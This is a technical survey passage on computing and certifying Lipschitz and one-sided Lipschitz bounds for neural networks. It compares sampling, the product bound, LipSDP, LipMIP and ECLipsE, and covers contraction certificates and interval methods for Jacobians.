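The largest value in a sample is only a lower bound on either constant. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes this point for L in a statistical setting, where a sample can give a lower confidence bound but not an upper one.

Gradient ascent starts from a random sample and moves each input in the direction that increases the norm or eigenvalue. This fails on a ReLU network because the Jacobian is constant within each linear region, so the gradient of the norm or eigenvalue is zero. One can instead move a pair of points to increase |f(x) − f(y)|/|x − y| for L, or (f(x) − f(y))·(x − y)/|x − y|² for osL, since these ratios change as the points move. The search can still stop at a local maximum, and its result is again only a lower bound.

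Random pairs of points without such a search give poor estimates in high dimension. In *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, Malherbe and Vayatis (2017) prove that, for a function with one output and two random points in the d-dimensional unit cube, the probability that the slope between the points exceeds any fixed fraction of L falls exponentially with d. This happens even for f(x) = x₁, where the gradient at any single point gives the correct value, L = 1. In 10,000 dimensions, two random points are typically about 41 apart, but their first coordinates differ by at most 1, so the slope between them is typically below 0.025.

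For a vector field, sampling random pairs of points can give the correct L but the wrong sign for osL. An example is the linear field in 10,000 dimensions that leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies all the others by −1. Every pair of points gives the correct L = 1. The one-sided constant is also 1, but the one-sided ratio is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of S, which is about −0.9998 for a random pair. The field therefore looks strongly contracting, although trajectories separate exponentially along the first coordinate.

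Computing the largest eigenvalue at each sampled point solves this problem, but the sample can still miss the region where the eigenvalue is large. If that region is a cube half as wide as the input space in every direction, it fills an eighth of the space in three dimensions and about 10⁻³⁰ of it in a hundred. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) shows that, in the worst case, an estimate of L from n random points is off by more than δ with probability at most 3exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where κ depends on d. To keep this bound small with δ = 0.1, n must be several times 10⁵/κ in three dimensions and several times 10¹⁹/κ in ten. A field whose Jacobian hardly varies needs far fewer samples, but this property can't be confirmed from the samples alone.

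### Changing the norm

A weighted norm can turn a positive one-sided constant negative, as it did for the matrix [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] in the first section. A weighted Euclidean norm measures length as |Qx| for an invertible matrix Q. The one-sided constant in this norm is the unweighted constant with J replaced by QJQ⁻¹, so the eigenvalue algorithms above still work.

For the leaky network with W = [[−10, 10], [10, −10]], the plain constant was 1.07. Choose a norm in which the difference x₁ − x₂ counts ten times as much as the sum x₁ + x₂. In these coordinates the two Jacobians become

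[[−1, −1], [0, −11]] and [[−1, 1], [0, −11]],

and the one-sided constant is −0.975. So the network contracts after all. In ordinary distance, the guarantee is

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ 10·exp(−0.975t)·|x(0) − y(0)|,

where the factor of 10 is the price of translating back from the weighted norm.

Centorrino and colleagues note that the logarithmic norm of a matrix is never below the largest real part of its eigenvalues, whatever the norm. Both Jacobians here have eigenvalues −1 and −11, so no norm, weighted or not, can reduce the constant below −1.

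The same norm also has to work for every Jacobian of the network. Consider

[[−1, 10], [0, −1]] and [[−1, 0], [10, −1]].

Both matrices have −1 as their only eigenvalue, and each contracts in a suitable weighted norm. Their average, [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], has an eigenvalue of 4, so its one-sided constant is at least 4 in any norm. By the sum and scaling rules, that constant is at most the average of the two matrices' constants, so at least one of them is 4 or more. A network with these two Jacobians in different regions therefore can't have a negative one-sided constant in any norm. For the same reason, two contracting fields must contract in the same norm for the sum rule to imply that their sum contracts.

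For leaky recurrent networks x′ = −x + Φ(Wx + u), *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) shows that Lyapunov diagonal stability of W − I, a classical stability condition, does not guarantee contraction in any fixed norm. Certifying contraction for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1 involves 2ⁿ matrix inequalities for n units, one for each way of setting the slopes to 0 or 1. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) replace these with a single linear matrix inequality, a sufficient condition given in *Contracting Neural Networks*. It requires a matrix that depends linearly on some unknowns to have no positive eigenvalue. The norm's weights P = QᵀQ are among the unknowns, so for a given contraction rate, a semidefinite program can search for a suitable norm and prove contraction in it at the same time.

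## How far above the true value are two-sided upper bounds?

A two-sided certificate can be far above osL because it exceeds L, because L exceeds osL, or both. The rotating matrix [[−1, 100], [−100, −1]] from earlier can be written as a two-layer ReLU network using x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For this network, the product bound is about 200, L is about 100 and osL is −1. Computing L exactly would lower the certificate from about 200 to about 100, which is still about 101 above osL. The gap between the certificate and L depends on the method and the network.

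### The product bound

The product bound equals L only if the direction that each weight matrix stretches most passes through the activation and arrives in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux estimate the loss when these directions are unrelated. Suppose that every weight matrix stretches one direction and sends all others to zero, so W_k = s_k u_k v_kᵀ with unit vectors u_k and v_k. For K matrices, the norm of the Jacobian is then

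s₁s₂…s_K × |v₂·D₁u₁| × … × |v_K·D_(K−1)u_(K−1)|,

where each D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. The product bound replaces every overlap |v·Du| by 1. But D can only keep or delete coordinates, so the best it can do is keep those where u and v have the same sign. For random unit vectors with many coordinates, the absolute values of the products u_iv_i add up to about 2/π, and half of this total comes from coordinates with matching signs. The largest overlap is therefore about 1/π. With five weight matrices there are four activation layers, so the product bound is too high by a factor of at least π⁴ ≈ 97.

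SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's estimate based on this idea, splits each weight matrix between the activation layers on either side of it. For each activation layer, it finds the activation pattern that gives the largest norm, then multiplies these norms across layers. The result is still too high in general, because the worst direction for one activation layer need not be the worst for the next. For wide layers, the search for the pattern is heuristic, so the result is not a guaranteed upper bound.

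They tested both on networks with 20 units per layer, trained to fit a random smooth function of two variables. With only two inputs, a fine grid gives a good approximation of L:

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest value on the grid | Product bound ÷ grid value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

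A grid can miss a narrow steep region, so the true ratios may be somewhat smaller. Even so, the product bound grew ninefold between four and seven layers while the grid value stayed the same. For the ten-layer network, a certified radius based on the product bound would be about a thousand times too small.

SeqLip lowers the ten-layer bound by a factor of 8, whereas the random model predicts π⁹, or about 30,000. Scaman and Virmaux present that model as the best case for their method. Trained weight matrices usually stretch several directions strongly, so the activations have more ways to pass on a large signal.

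Scaman and Virmaux give an algorithm, AutoLip, that computes a product bound for networks that are not simple chains. It goes through the network's operations in order. For each operation, it multiplies each input's bound by the largest partial derivative with respect to that input, then adds up the products. A residual block x + g(x), for example, gets the bound 1 + L(g). On AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, AutoLip returns 3.6×10⁷ and the heuristic SeqLip returns 5.5×10⁶. With a margin of 10, the AutoLip bound certifies a radius of 2×10⁻⁷. Scaman and Virmaux leave open how close either number is to the true constant.

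### Slope constraints

The product bound holds for any activation with slopes between −1 and 1, but the slopes of ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid lie between 0 and 1. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) uses functions of the form σ(μx) − σ(λx) to show how much this narrower range can lower the Lipschitz constant. For σ(3x) − σ(2x), the product bound is 5.1. The Lipschitz constant can be as large as 5 if σ can have any slope from −1 to 1, but it is at most 3 if the slopes lie between 0 and 1. For σ = ReLU, the function is ReLU(x), whose constant is 1.

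LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, builds the slope limits into a semidefinite program. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δz_i be the resulting change in the input to hidden unit i, and Δh_i the change in its output. Slopes between 0 and 1 put Δh_i between 0 and Δz_i, so

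Δh_i(Δz_i − Δh_i) ≥ 0.

For a two-layer network, Δz = W₁Δx and the output changes by W₂Δh. Now choose a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 for each unit and look for the smallest ρ such that

|W₂Δh|² + 2Σλ_iΔh_i(Δz_i − Δh_i) ≤ ρ|Δx|²

for all vectors Δx and Δh. In the actual network the sum is never negative, so |W₂Δh|² ≤ ρ|Δx|², which proves L ≤ √ρ. The condition is a linear matrix inequality, because both sides are quadratic in Δx and Δh, with coefficients that are linear in ρ and the multipliers. A solver can therefore find the best multipliers. For σ(3x) − σ(2x) the optimum is exactly 3. Deeper networks need one larger matrix with multipliers for the units of every layer.

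*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that one choice of multipliers, the same for all units in a layer, gives exactly the product bound, so the optimum over multipliers is never worse than that bound.

Fazlyab and colleagues describe three variants of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, and LipSDP-Neuron has one per unit. LipSDP-Network, which they call the most accurate, adds a constraint for every pair of units. But Xu and Sivaranjani point out in *ECLipsE* that LipSDP-Network does not give a valid upper bound, citing a counterexample by Pauli and colleagues. The extra constraint requires Δh_i − Δh_j to lie between 0 and Δz_i − Δz_j. If the input to one ReLU rises from 0 to 1 while the input to another rises from −1 to 0, both inputs change by 1, so the constraint requires the outputs to change equally. But the outputs change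 by 1 and 0. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), whose Lipschitz constant L is 1, the pairwise constraint alone makes every positive ρ feasible, so LipSDP-Network would give 0 as an upper bound on L. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues states LipSDP with the set of multipliers that includes these pairwise terms, so an implementation based on it needs to set them to zero to give a valid bound.

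The evidence that LipSDP-Neuron is nearly exact is also weaker than it looks. On networks with five hidden layers, trained to classify MNIST handwritten digits, Fazlyab and colleagues found that its bound was close to ‖W_K…W₁‖, the norm of the product of all weight matrices. They treat this norm as a lower bound on L and conclude that LipSDP almost equals the true constant. But for a ReLU network, ‖W_K…W₁‖ is the norm of the Jacobian with every unit active, and there may be no input that activates every unit, so the norm can exceed L. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes the identity, has ‖W₂W₁‖ = 2 and L = 1.

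### Bounds over a region, and exact values

Measuring the error of a bound requires the exact constant, and methods that compute it work over a bounded region. Most of them begin with bound propagation, which starts from a known interval for each network input and computes intervals for every unit's input and output, layer by layer. A unit has slope 1 throughout the region if its input interval is entirely positive, and slope 0 if it is entirely negative. Otherwise, its slope is only known to lie between 0 and 1. A second pass, from the output back to the input, uses these slopes to compute an interval for each entry of the Jacobian.

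On the region from 0.5 to 1, this gives exactly 1 for the identity network, because one unit is always on and the other always off. On the region from −1 to 1, the bound rises to 2, because the intervals don't capture the fact that the two units are never on together. In deep networks this looseness compounds across layers, so the intervals can become very wide. Kuang and colleagues note that the method becomes uninformative on large regions.

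LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, keeps the information that intervals lose. It introduces a variable a_i for each hidden unit, equal to 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, together with linear inequalities that tie a_i to the sign of the unit's input. The gradient calculation multiplies each a_i by some number y. If bound propagation has shown that |y| ≤ B, the product p = a_i·y also has a linear description:

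−B·a_i ≤ p ≤ B·a_i and y − B(1 − a_i) ≤ p ≤ y + B(1 − a_i).

The first pair forces p = 0 when a_i = 0, and the second forces p = y when a_i = 1. A mixed-integer solver then maximises the gradient norm over all inputs in the region, so only reachable patterns count. Letting each a_i take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program, which is fast to solve and gives an upper bound. Stopping the mixed-integer solver early also gives a valid upper bound.

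In 2020 Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of other methods on two sets of networks. For the first set, which had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, they measured errors within boxes of size 0.1 around an image. They trained the second set on synthetic data and measured errors over the whole unit cube. These networks had ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units.

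| Method | Kind of result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest of random samples | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Bound propagation (FastLip) | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
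| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip | heuristic | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
| Product bound | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

The ranking of the upper bounds depends on the region. In the small boxes, many units cannot switch, which favours the two methods that use the region. On the whole cube, they lose most of that advantage, and LipSDP is by far the most accurate valid bound.

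LipSDP was at a disadvantage in the digit test because it bounds the Euclidean constant over the entire input space, while the test measured the constant in another norm over a small box. To convert the Euclidean product bound to that norm, Jordan and Dimakis multiplied it by √d, where d is the number of inputs. For 784 pixels, this factor is 28. The conversion is exact only if all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude. The converted product bound was 3.1 times too high, so the conversion inflated it by at most that factor, but the table does not show how much of LipSDP's error comes from the conversion.

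CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients, gave estimates that were 37% too low on the digits and 28% too high on the synthetic data. Determining whether an estimate was too low or too high required the exact value. Jordan and Dimakis also followed one network through training and found that the errors of the estimates grew, so tests on untrained networks can make a method look better than it is.

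These networks had only 60 or 70 hidden units, yet LipMIP's time on the digits averaged 69 seconds, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds.

### Larger networks

LipSDP becomes slow as networks grow, because its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. Fazlyab and colleagues split very deep networks into five-layer parts, bounded each part and multiplied the bounds. Like the product bound, this ignores misalignment between the pieces it multiplies, so the bound loosens at every cut.

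ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, goes through the network one layer at a time without cutting it. After each layer it stores a matrix M for which

Δhᵀ M Δh ≤ |Δx|²,

where Δh is the change in that layer's output. This confines Δh to an ellipsoid, whereas the product bound confines it to a ball and so loses all information about direction. The last weight matrix W then gives L² ≤ λmax(W M⁻¹Wᵀ). At each layer the method chooses the multipliers that are best for the next weight matrix. They need not be best for the network as a whole, so the result can be slightly looser than LipSDP-Neuron. For n hidden layers of m units, Xu and Sivaranjani put the cost at nm⁴, against n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula, which lowers the cost to nm³.

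| Method | Network | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 hidden layer of 3,000 units | 12 min |
| LipSDP-Neuron, cut into parts | 500 hidden layers of 100 units | 12 min |
| ECLipsE | 3 layers of width 100 | 4 min 46 s |
| ECLipsE | 50 layers of width 300 | over 30 min |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50 layers of width 1,000 | 16 s |

The times come from different computers, but the differences are large enough to matter anyway. A fast method does not always give a sensible answer, though. Xu and Sivaranjani also ran LipDiff, which replaces the semidefinite program with an eigenvalue problem suited to graphics processors. On 50-layer networks, it returned values 10⁴ to 10⁶ times the product bound.

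Syed and Hu improve ECLipsE-Fast by changing its formula for the multipliers. The best formula depends on the network, so they compute several bounds and keep the smallest, which is valid because each is an upper bound. This lowered the bound by 3 to 8% on four three-layer MNIST networks, for example from 18.79 to 17.32, and from 74.57 to 67.64 on a random 100-layer network. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) builds stability conditions for feedback systems on this family of bounds, partly because ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth.

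*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses information about the region to bound the range of every unit's input at each layer and narrow the unit's slope limits. A unit that is always on gets a slope of exactly 1 instead of a range from 0 to 1. If the region is small enough, all slopes become known and the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is the best possible value. The amount of computation still grows only linearly with depth. This combination removes LipSDP's main disadvantage in the 2020 comparison, although a small region supports only a local guarantee.

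### Comparisons with the product bound

Nobody knows the exact constant of a network with 50 layers of width 1,000, so papers on large networks usually report their bound as a fraction of the product bound. Xu and Sivaranjani do this in their ECLipsE experiments, where the fraction falls as the networks get deeper. A small fraction doesn't necessarily mean that the new bound is accurate, since the product bound may be very poor. Kuang and colleagues infer from the results of Fazlyab and colleagues that the product bound can exceed the true constant by more than 10²⁰ on a random network with 100 layers.

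They also prove that rescaling the weights can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large without changing the function. Since ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for a > 0, dividing the weights into a hidden unit by 1,000 and multiplying the weights out of it by 1,000 leaves the output unchanged, but can greatly increase the product of the norms. LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound before and after, because its multipliers compensate for the change. Its bound would then be much smaller relative to the product bound, but no closer to L.

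The same freedom can make the product bound smaller. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of an MNIST network with three layers of width 100:

| Bound | Value | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product bound after the best rescaling found | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling alone achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. The rescaled product bound is therefore a fairer baseline for a new method. The true constant of this network is unknown, so even the bound of 17.88 could be several times too high.

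A more basic weakness is that LipSDP and ECLipsE do not use the biases. Consider 50 pairs of hidden units,

f(x) = Σ [ReLU(x − b_i) − ReLU(x − c_i)].

If every b_i is 0 and every c_i is 1, all the pairs rise together on the interval from 0 to 1 and L = 50. If b_i = 2i and c_i = 2i + 1, each pair rises on its own interval and L = 1. If b_i = c_i for every pair, f is zero everywhere and L = 0. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a valid bound that depends only on the weights must be at least 50. LipSDP-Neuron gives exactly 50, and the product bound gives 100. Kuang and colleagues prove that ignoring biases can loosen a bound by a factor proportional to the width in each layer, and therefore by a factor exponential in depth.

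Units that never switch on cause a similar loss. In ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), the outer unit never receives a positive input, so the function is zero. The product bound is 10⁶, and LipSDP gives the same number because a suitable bias on the outer unit would produce a slope of that size. Bound propagation immediately finds the correct value, zero, even on a large region. Kuang and colleagues mention an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that reduces some of these losses by running an exponential-time search around the semidefinite program.

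Training can also close the gap by lowering the bound. Many settings of a network's weights usually compute nearly the same function, and a penalty on the product bound favours the settings where that bound is low. Kuang and colleagues prove this for a simple case, a chain of square matrices whose product is the identity. The product bound is at least 1, and it equals 1 exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally. If a penalty drives the bound to this minimum, the bound becomes exact.

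For real networks, they replaced ReLU with a pair of activations, cos z and sin z. This pair preserves all small distances in z, so no unit can be permanently off. They tested it on autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, and required every method to keep its bound on L at or below 1. With the new activations and a penalty on the product bound, the reconstruction error on MNIST was 12 to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. ReLU networks trained with the same penalty did no better than the linear method at any size. A low product bound is therefore achievable, but requiring one of ReLU networks can rule out many functions whose true constant is small enough.

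### Transformers

The methods above are for networks that alternate weight matrices with simple activations. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also use attention, and plain attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. A transformer represents each piece of text, called a token, as a vector. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of dot products.

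Three tokens that are single numbers, x, s and −s, are enough to show the problem. Leaving out the weight matrices, attention changes the first token to

(x·exp(x²) + s·exp(xs) − s·exp(−xs)) / (exp(x²) + exp(xs) + exp(−xs)).

At x = 0, the slope of this expression with respect to x is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and about 6,700 for s = 100. A small change in x shifts the weights between two tokens that are far apart, and the effect grows with the square of the distance between them.

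Transformers limit the size of the vectors with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε). This gives the attention step a finite Lipschitz constant, but the slope of the normalisation step rises to 1/√ε when all entries of a vector are nearly equal. With PyTorch's default of ε = 10⁻⁵, that slope is about 316. In a transformer with 24 blocks that each normalise once, the product bound is then 316²⁴ ≈ 10⁶⁰, even if every other factor is 1.

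Vectors with nearly equal entries may never occur when the model reads real text. A local method could bound the slope of the normalisation step by 1 throughout a region if it could prove that the variance there stays above 1. But the proof has to cover every block, and the intervals it relies on widen from one block to the next.

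## How can an upper bound on the one-sided constant be certified directly?

A direct certificate bounds the dot product (f(x) − f(y))·(x − y), so it can use cancellations that the two-sided constant does not capture. For a whole network, one can write the bound as a single matrix inequality, using the same slope limits as LipSDP, the semidefinite bound on L. For a box of inputs, one can instead compute intervals for the entries of the Jacobian and bound the eigenvalues of every matrix with entries in those intervals.

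### A matrix inequality for two layers

Hashemi and colleagues number the weight matrices from 0, so a two-layer field is f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b). Here φ applies an activation with slopes between 0 and 1 to each coordinate. As in LipSDP, a change Δx in the input changes the hidden units' outputs by a vector Δh that satisfies

Δh_i((W₀Δx)_i − Δh_i) ≥ 0 for every unit i.

The output of f changes by W₁Δh, so the aim is to show that Δx·W₁Δh ≤ ν|Δx|². Choose a multiplier t_i > 0 for each unit and let T be the diagonal matrix of these multipliers. It is enough that

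2Δx·W₁Δh − 2ν|Δx|² + 2Σt_iΔh_i((W₀Δx)_i − Δh_i) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δh, including combinations that the network never produces. For the combinations it does produce, the sum is at least zero, so dropping it leaves the inequality we want. The left-hand side is the quadratic form of the matrix

[[−2νI, W₀ᵀT + W₁], [TW₀ + W₁ᵀ, −2T]].

If there is a positive diagonal T for which this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, then osL(f) ≤ ν. The matrix entries are linear in ν and T, so a semidefinite program can find the smallest ν that meets this condition.

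Hashemi and colleagues prove a more general theorem that covers any quadratic inequality between Δx and the change in the output. Bounds on L, bounds on osL and some stability conditions differ only in one matrix that the user supplies. They name one-sided bounds as an application, but their experiments cover only L and stability.

The bound on osL is never worse than LipSDP's bound on L. If LipSDP proves L(f) ≤ ℓ, we can divide its inequality by ℓ and apply 2Δx·Δf ≤ ℓ|Δx|² + |Δf|²/ℓ, where Δf is the change in the output. This gives the inequality above with ν = ℓ.

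### A rotation with ReLU

Let W₀ = I, W₁ = [[−1, 10], [−10, −1]] and b = 0, with ReLU as the activation. Each quadrant of the plane has its own activation pattern:

| Units on | Jacobian | Largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | [[0, 0], [0, 0]] | 0 | 0 |
| first | [[−1, 0], [−10, 0]] | 4.52 | 10.05 |
| second | [[0, 10], [0, −1]] | 4.52 | 10.05 |
| both | [[−1, 10], [−10, −1]] | −1 | 10.05 |

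So osL = (√101 − 1)/2 ≈ 4.52 and L = √101 ≈ 10.05.

For the certificate, try T = tI. Eliminating Δh from the matrix inequality leaves the condition

ν ≥ (t + 101/t − 2)/4.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √101, where it equals (√101 − 1)/2, so the certificate is exact. The bound depends heavily on the multiplier t. At t = 1 it is 25, which is larger than L.

The linear field W₁x has osL = −1, so its trajectories approach each other. Inserting a ReLU raises the constant to 4.52, although ReLU by itself never increases the distance between two points. The entries 10 and −10 cancel in the symmetric part only when both units are on, because turning one off removes one of the entries. Checking only the weight matrix would therefore give the wrong answer about contraction.

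With damping, bounding the one-sided constant directly can prove contraction when a bound from the two-sided constant L cannot. The matrix inequality proves that the field −5x + W₁ReLU(x) contracts at rate 0.48, while using L gives only osL ≤ 5.05.

The inequality also proves contraction for the field G built earlier from the three-unit network, with damping c = 1, where the product bound failed. The multipliers √3, √3/2 and √3/2 give ν = √3/2 for the undamped part, which equals its one-sided constant, so osL(G) ≤ √3/2 − 1 ≈ −0.13. In general, for a field of the form (0, f(x)), the best ν is half of LipSDP's bound on L(f).

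### Linear terms, depth and regions

Setting Δh = 0 in the inequality leaves −2ν|Δx|² ≤ 0, so ν can't be negative. Proving contraction therefore requires a linear term outside the activations. For f(x) = Ax + W₁φ(W₀x + b), the top-left block of the matrix becomes A + Aᵀ − 2νI, and ν can then be negative. If the linear term is written with ReLUs instead, ν again can't be negative. For example, the best certificate for −x = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) is ν = 0, although the true constant is −1.

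A deeper network needs a larger matrix, as in LipSDP. Like LipSDP, the method also ignores biases, so it includes activation patterns that no input produces, and the resulting error can double with each layer. For example, a network with k hidden layers that each compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is the identity function, with osL = 1. With all units on, the slope would be 2ᵏ, so the certificate is at least 2ᵏ, or 1,024 for ten hidden layers.

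Restricting the inputs to a region recovers some of the accuracy. Hashemi and colleagues first use bound propagation to find units that can't switch within the region. The constraint for each of these units becomes an equation, so its multiplier can have either sign. For a handwritten-digit classifier, their bound on L fell from 14.4 globally to 6.8 on a box of half-width 0.059 around one image. This more than doubled the certified change per pixel, from 0.028 to 0.059. The local bound approaches the global one as the region grows.

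The matrix is as large as LipSDP's, so doubling the number of hidden units multiplies the amount of computation by about 16, by Xu and Sivaranjani's estimate. The largest network Hashemi and colleagues tested is the digit classifier, which has 784 inputs and 200 hidden units.

### Recurrent networks

The leaky recurrent network x′ = −x + Φ(Wx + u) is a two-layer field with W₀ = W, W₁ = I and the linear term −x. In a weighted norm √(x·Px), the matrix inequality becomes

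[[−2(1 − c)P, P + WᵀT], [P + TW, −2T]] has no positive eigenvalue.

*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* proves that when this condition holds, the network contracts at rate c for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1. For 100 units, the condition is a single inequality on a matrix with 200 rows, while the exact test requires 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ inequalities. The condition is sufficient but not, in general, necessary.

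The single matrix inequality is exact when W is a scaled rotation, W = [[0, w], [−w, 0]] with w > 0. When exactly one unit is on, the Jacobian is [[−1, w], [0, −1]] or [[−1, 0], [−w, −1]], and the plain one-sided constant is w/2 − 1. The network therefore contracts in the plain norm if w < 2, and the matrix inequality proves the exact rate, 1 − w/2, with P = I and T = I/w. A proof that uses only the two-sided constant of Φ(Wx + u) works only for w < 1, and so does the version of the matrix inequality for activations with slopes between −1 and 1. Using the fact that the activation never decreases thus doubles the range of w for which contraction can be proved.

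For w = 4, no weighted Euclidean norm works, because the first Jacobian contracts only if P₂₂ > 4P₁₁ and the second only if P₁₁ > 4P₂₂. The same argument rules out such a norm for every w ≥ 2, so for this family the polynomial-time test finds a suitable norm whenever one exists.

The test is also exact for symmetric W whose largest eigenvalue α is between 0 and 1. It proves contraction at rate 1 − α, the rate that Centorrino and colleagues found. No faster rate holds for all of these activations, because one with slope 1 everywhere gives a linear system whose slowest mode decays at rate 1 − α.

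A network can never pass the test if one group of its units is unstable alone and the rest stabilises it, even if the network as a whole contracts. This is because a network passes only if every group of its units also passes on its own, with only its internal connections.

### Intervals for the Jacobian

Nugroho, Hoang and colleagues (2020), in *New Insights on One-Sided Lipschitz and Quadratically-Inner Bounded Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, write the constant over a region as the maximum of the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part S(x). They propose bounding it with Gershgorin's theorem. Each row of S gives a sum of the diagonal entry and the absolute values of the other entries. The largest of these sums is at least the largest eigenvalue, and it can be negative if the diagonal entries are negative enough.

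Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, uses a sharper test. Davydov uses bound propagation to find an interval for each entry of S over a box of inputs, and then builds one matrix G for the whole box. Its diagonal entries are the upper ends of the intervals for the diagonal of S, and its other entries are the largest absolute values that the corresponding entries of S can take. G is called a Metzler majorant, after the name for matrices without negative off-diagonal entries. For any vector v,

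v·S(x)v ≤ Σ G_ij|v_i||v_j|,

so the largest eigenvalue of G bounds osL on the box. The test needs only one eigenvalue computation per box, and its bound is never worse than Gershgorin's sums for G.

In the ReLU example, the diagonal entries of S range from −1 to 0 and the off-diagonal entry from −5 to 5. So G = [[0, 5], [5, 0]] and the bound is 5, slightly above the true value of 4.52. The bound is loose because the intervals bound each entry separately, whereas the unit that produces an off-diagonal 5 also puts −1 on the diagonal.

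The majorant also discards the signs of off-diagonal entries. For example, a 3×3 matrix with −1.5 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else has a largest eigenvalue of −0.5. Its majorant has 1 in place of each −1, which raises the largest eigenvalue to 0.5, so the test fails even though the intervals are exact.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) avoids this loss by computing the largest eigenvalue over the box of matrices exactly. A box of d×d matrices has up to 2^(d²) corners, but only 2^d of them need to be checked. For a fixed vector v, the worst matrix raises v·Av above its value at the center of the box by the sum of |v_i||v_j| times the half-width of entry ij, and the corner that achieves this depends only on the signs of v's coordinates. For d = 10, this means 1,024 eigenvalue computations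 instead of more than 10³⁰. The number of corners to check still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which is unsurprising because the exact test on a box of matrices is NP-hard, but it doesn't depend on the number of hidden units.

The way an expression is written can matter as much as the eigenvalue test. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent, so a formula that repeats a variable gives wider intervals. Harapanahalli and colleagues show this for a one-dimensional contraction condition, which requires a certain expression to be at most zero. The usual symmetric form gives the interval [−5.75, 1.5], which includes positive values and so can't establish the condition. An algebraically equal factored form gives [−5, 0], which does establish it.

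### Splitting the region

If a box fails the test, Davydov splits it in half along every coordinate and tests each of the 2^d smaller boxes, because smaller boxes give narrower intervals. With a smooth activation, the intervals shrink to the exact entries as the boxes shrink, and the only remaining looseness comes from the loss of signs.

Convergence is not guaranteed for ReLU. In the example above, any box with the origin in its interior contains all four activation patterns, so the interval bound there is 5 no matter how small the box is. Splitting exactly along the two axes fixes this and gives 4.52, but in a deeper network the borders between regions bend and don't line up with boxes. Davydov's experiment uses softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation of ReLU.

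### Norms that vary from point to point

Sometimes a field contracts, but a proof in the plain norm, or even in one weighted norm, is not possible over a large region. A contraction metric allows the weights to change with x. It assigns each point a positive definite matrix M(x) and measures a small displacement v there by √(v·M(x)v). The field contracts at rate c in this metric if

M(x)J(x) + J(x)ᵀM(x) + Ṁ(x) + 2cM(x)

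has no positive eigenvalue at any x, where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along a trajectory. A constant M gives an ordinary weighted norm.

Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, tests the idea on the field (−x₁, −x₂ + x₁²) over the square [−2, 2]². The symmetric part of its Jacobian has eigenvalues −1 ± |x₁|, so the Euclidean one-sided constant is 1. But the coordinates x₁ and x₂ + x₁² both decay at rate 1, so measuring distance in them gives a metric that proves contraction.

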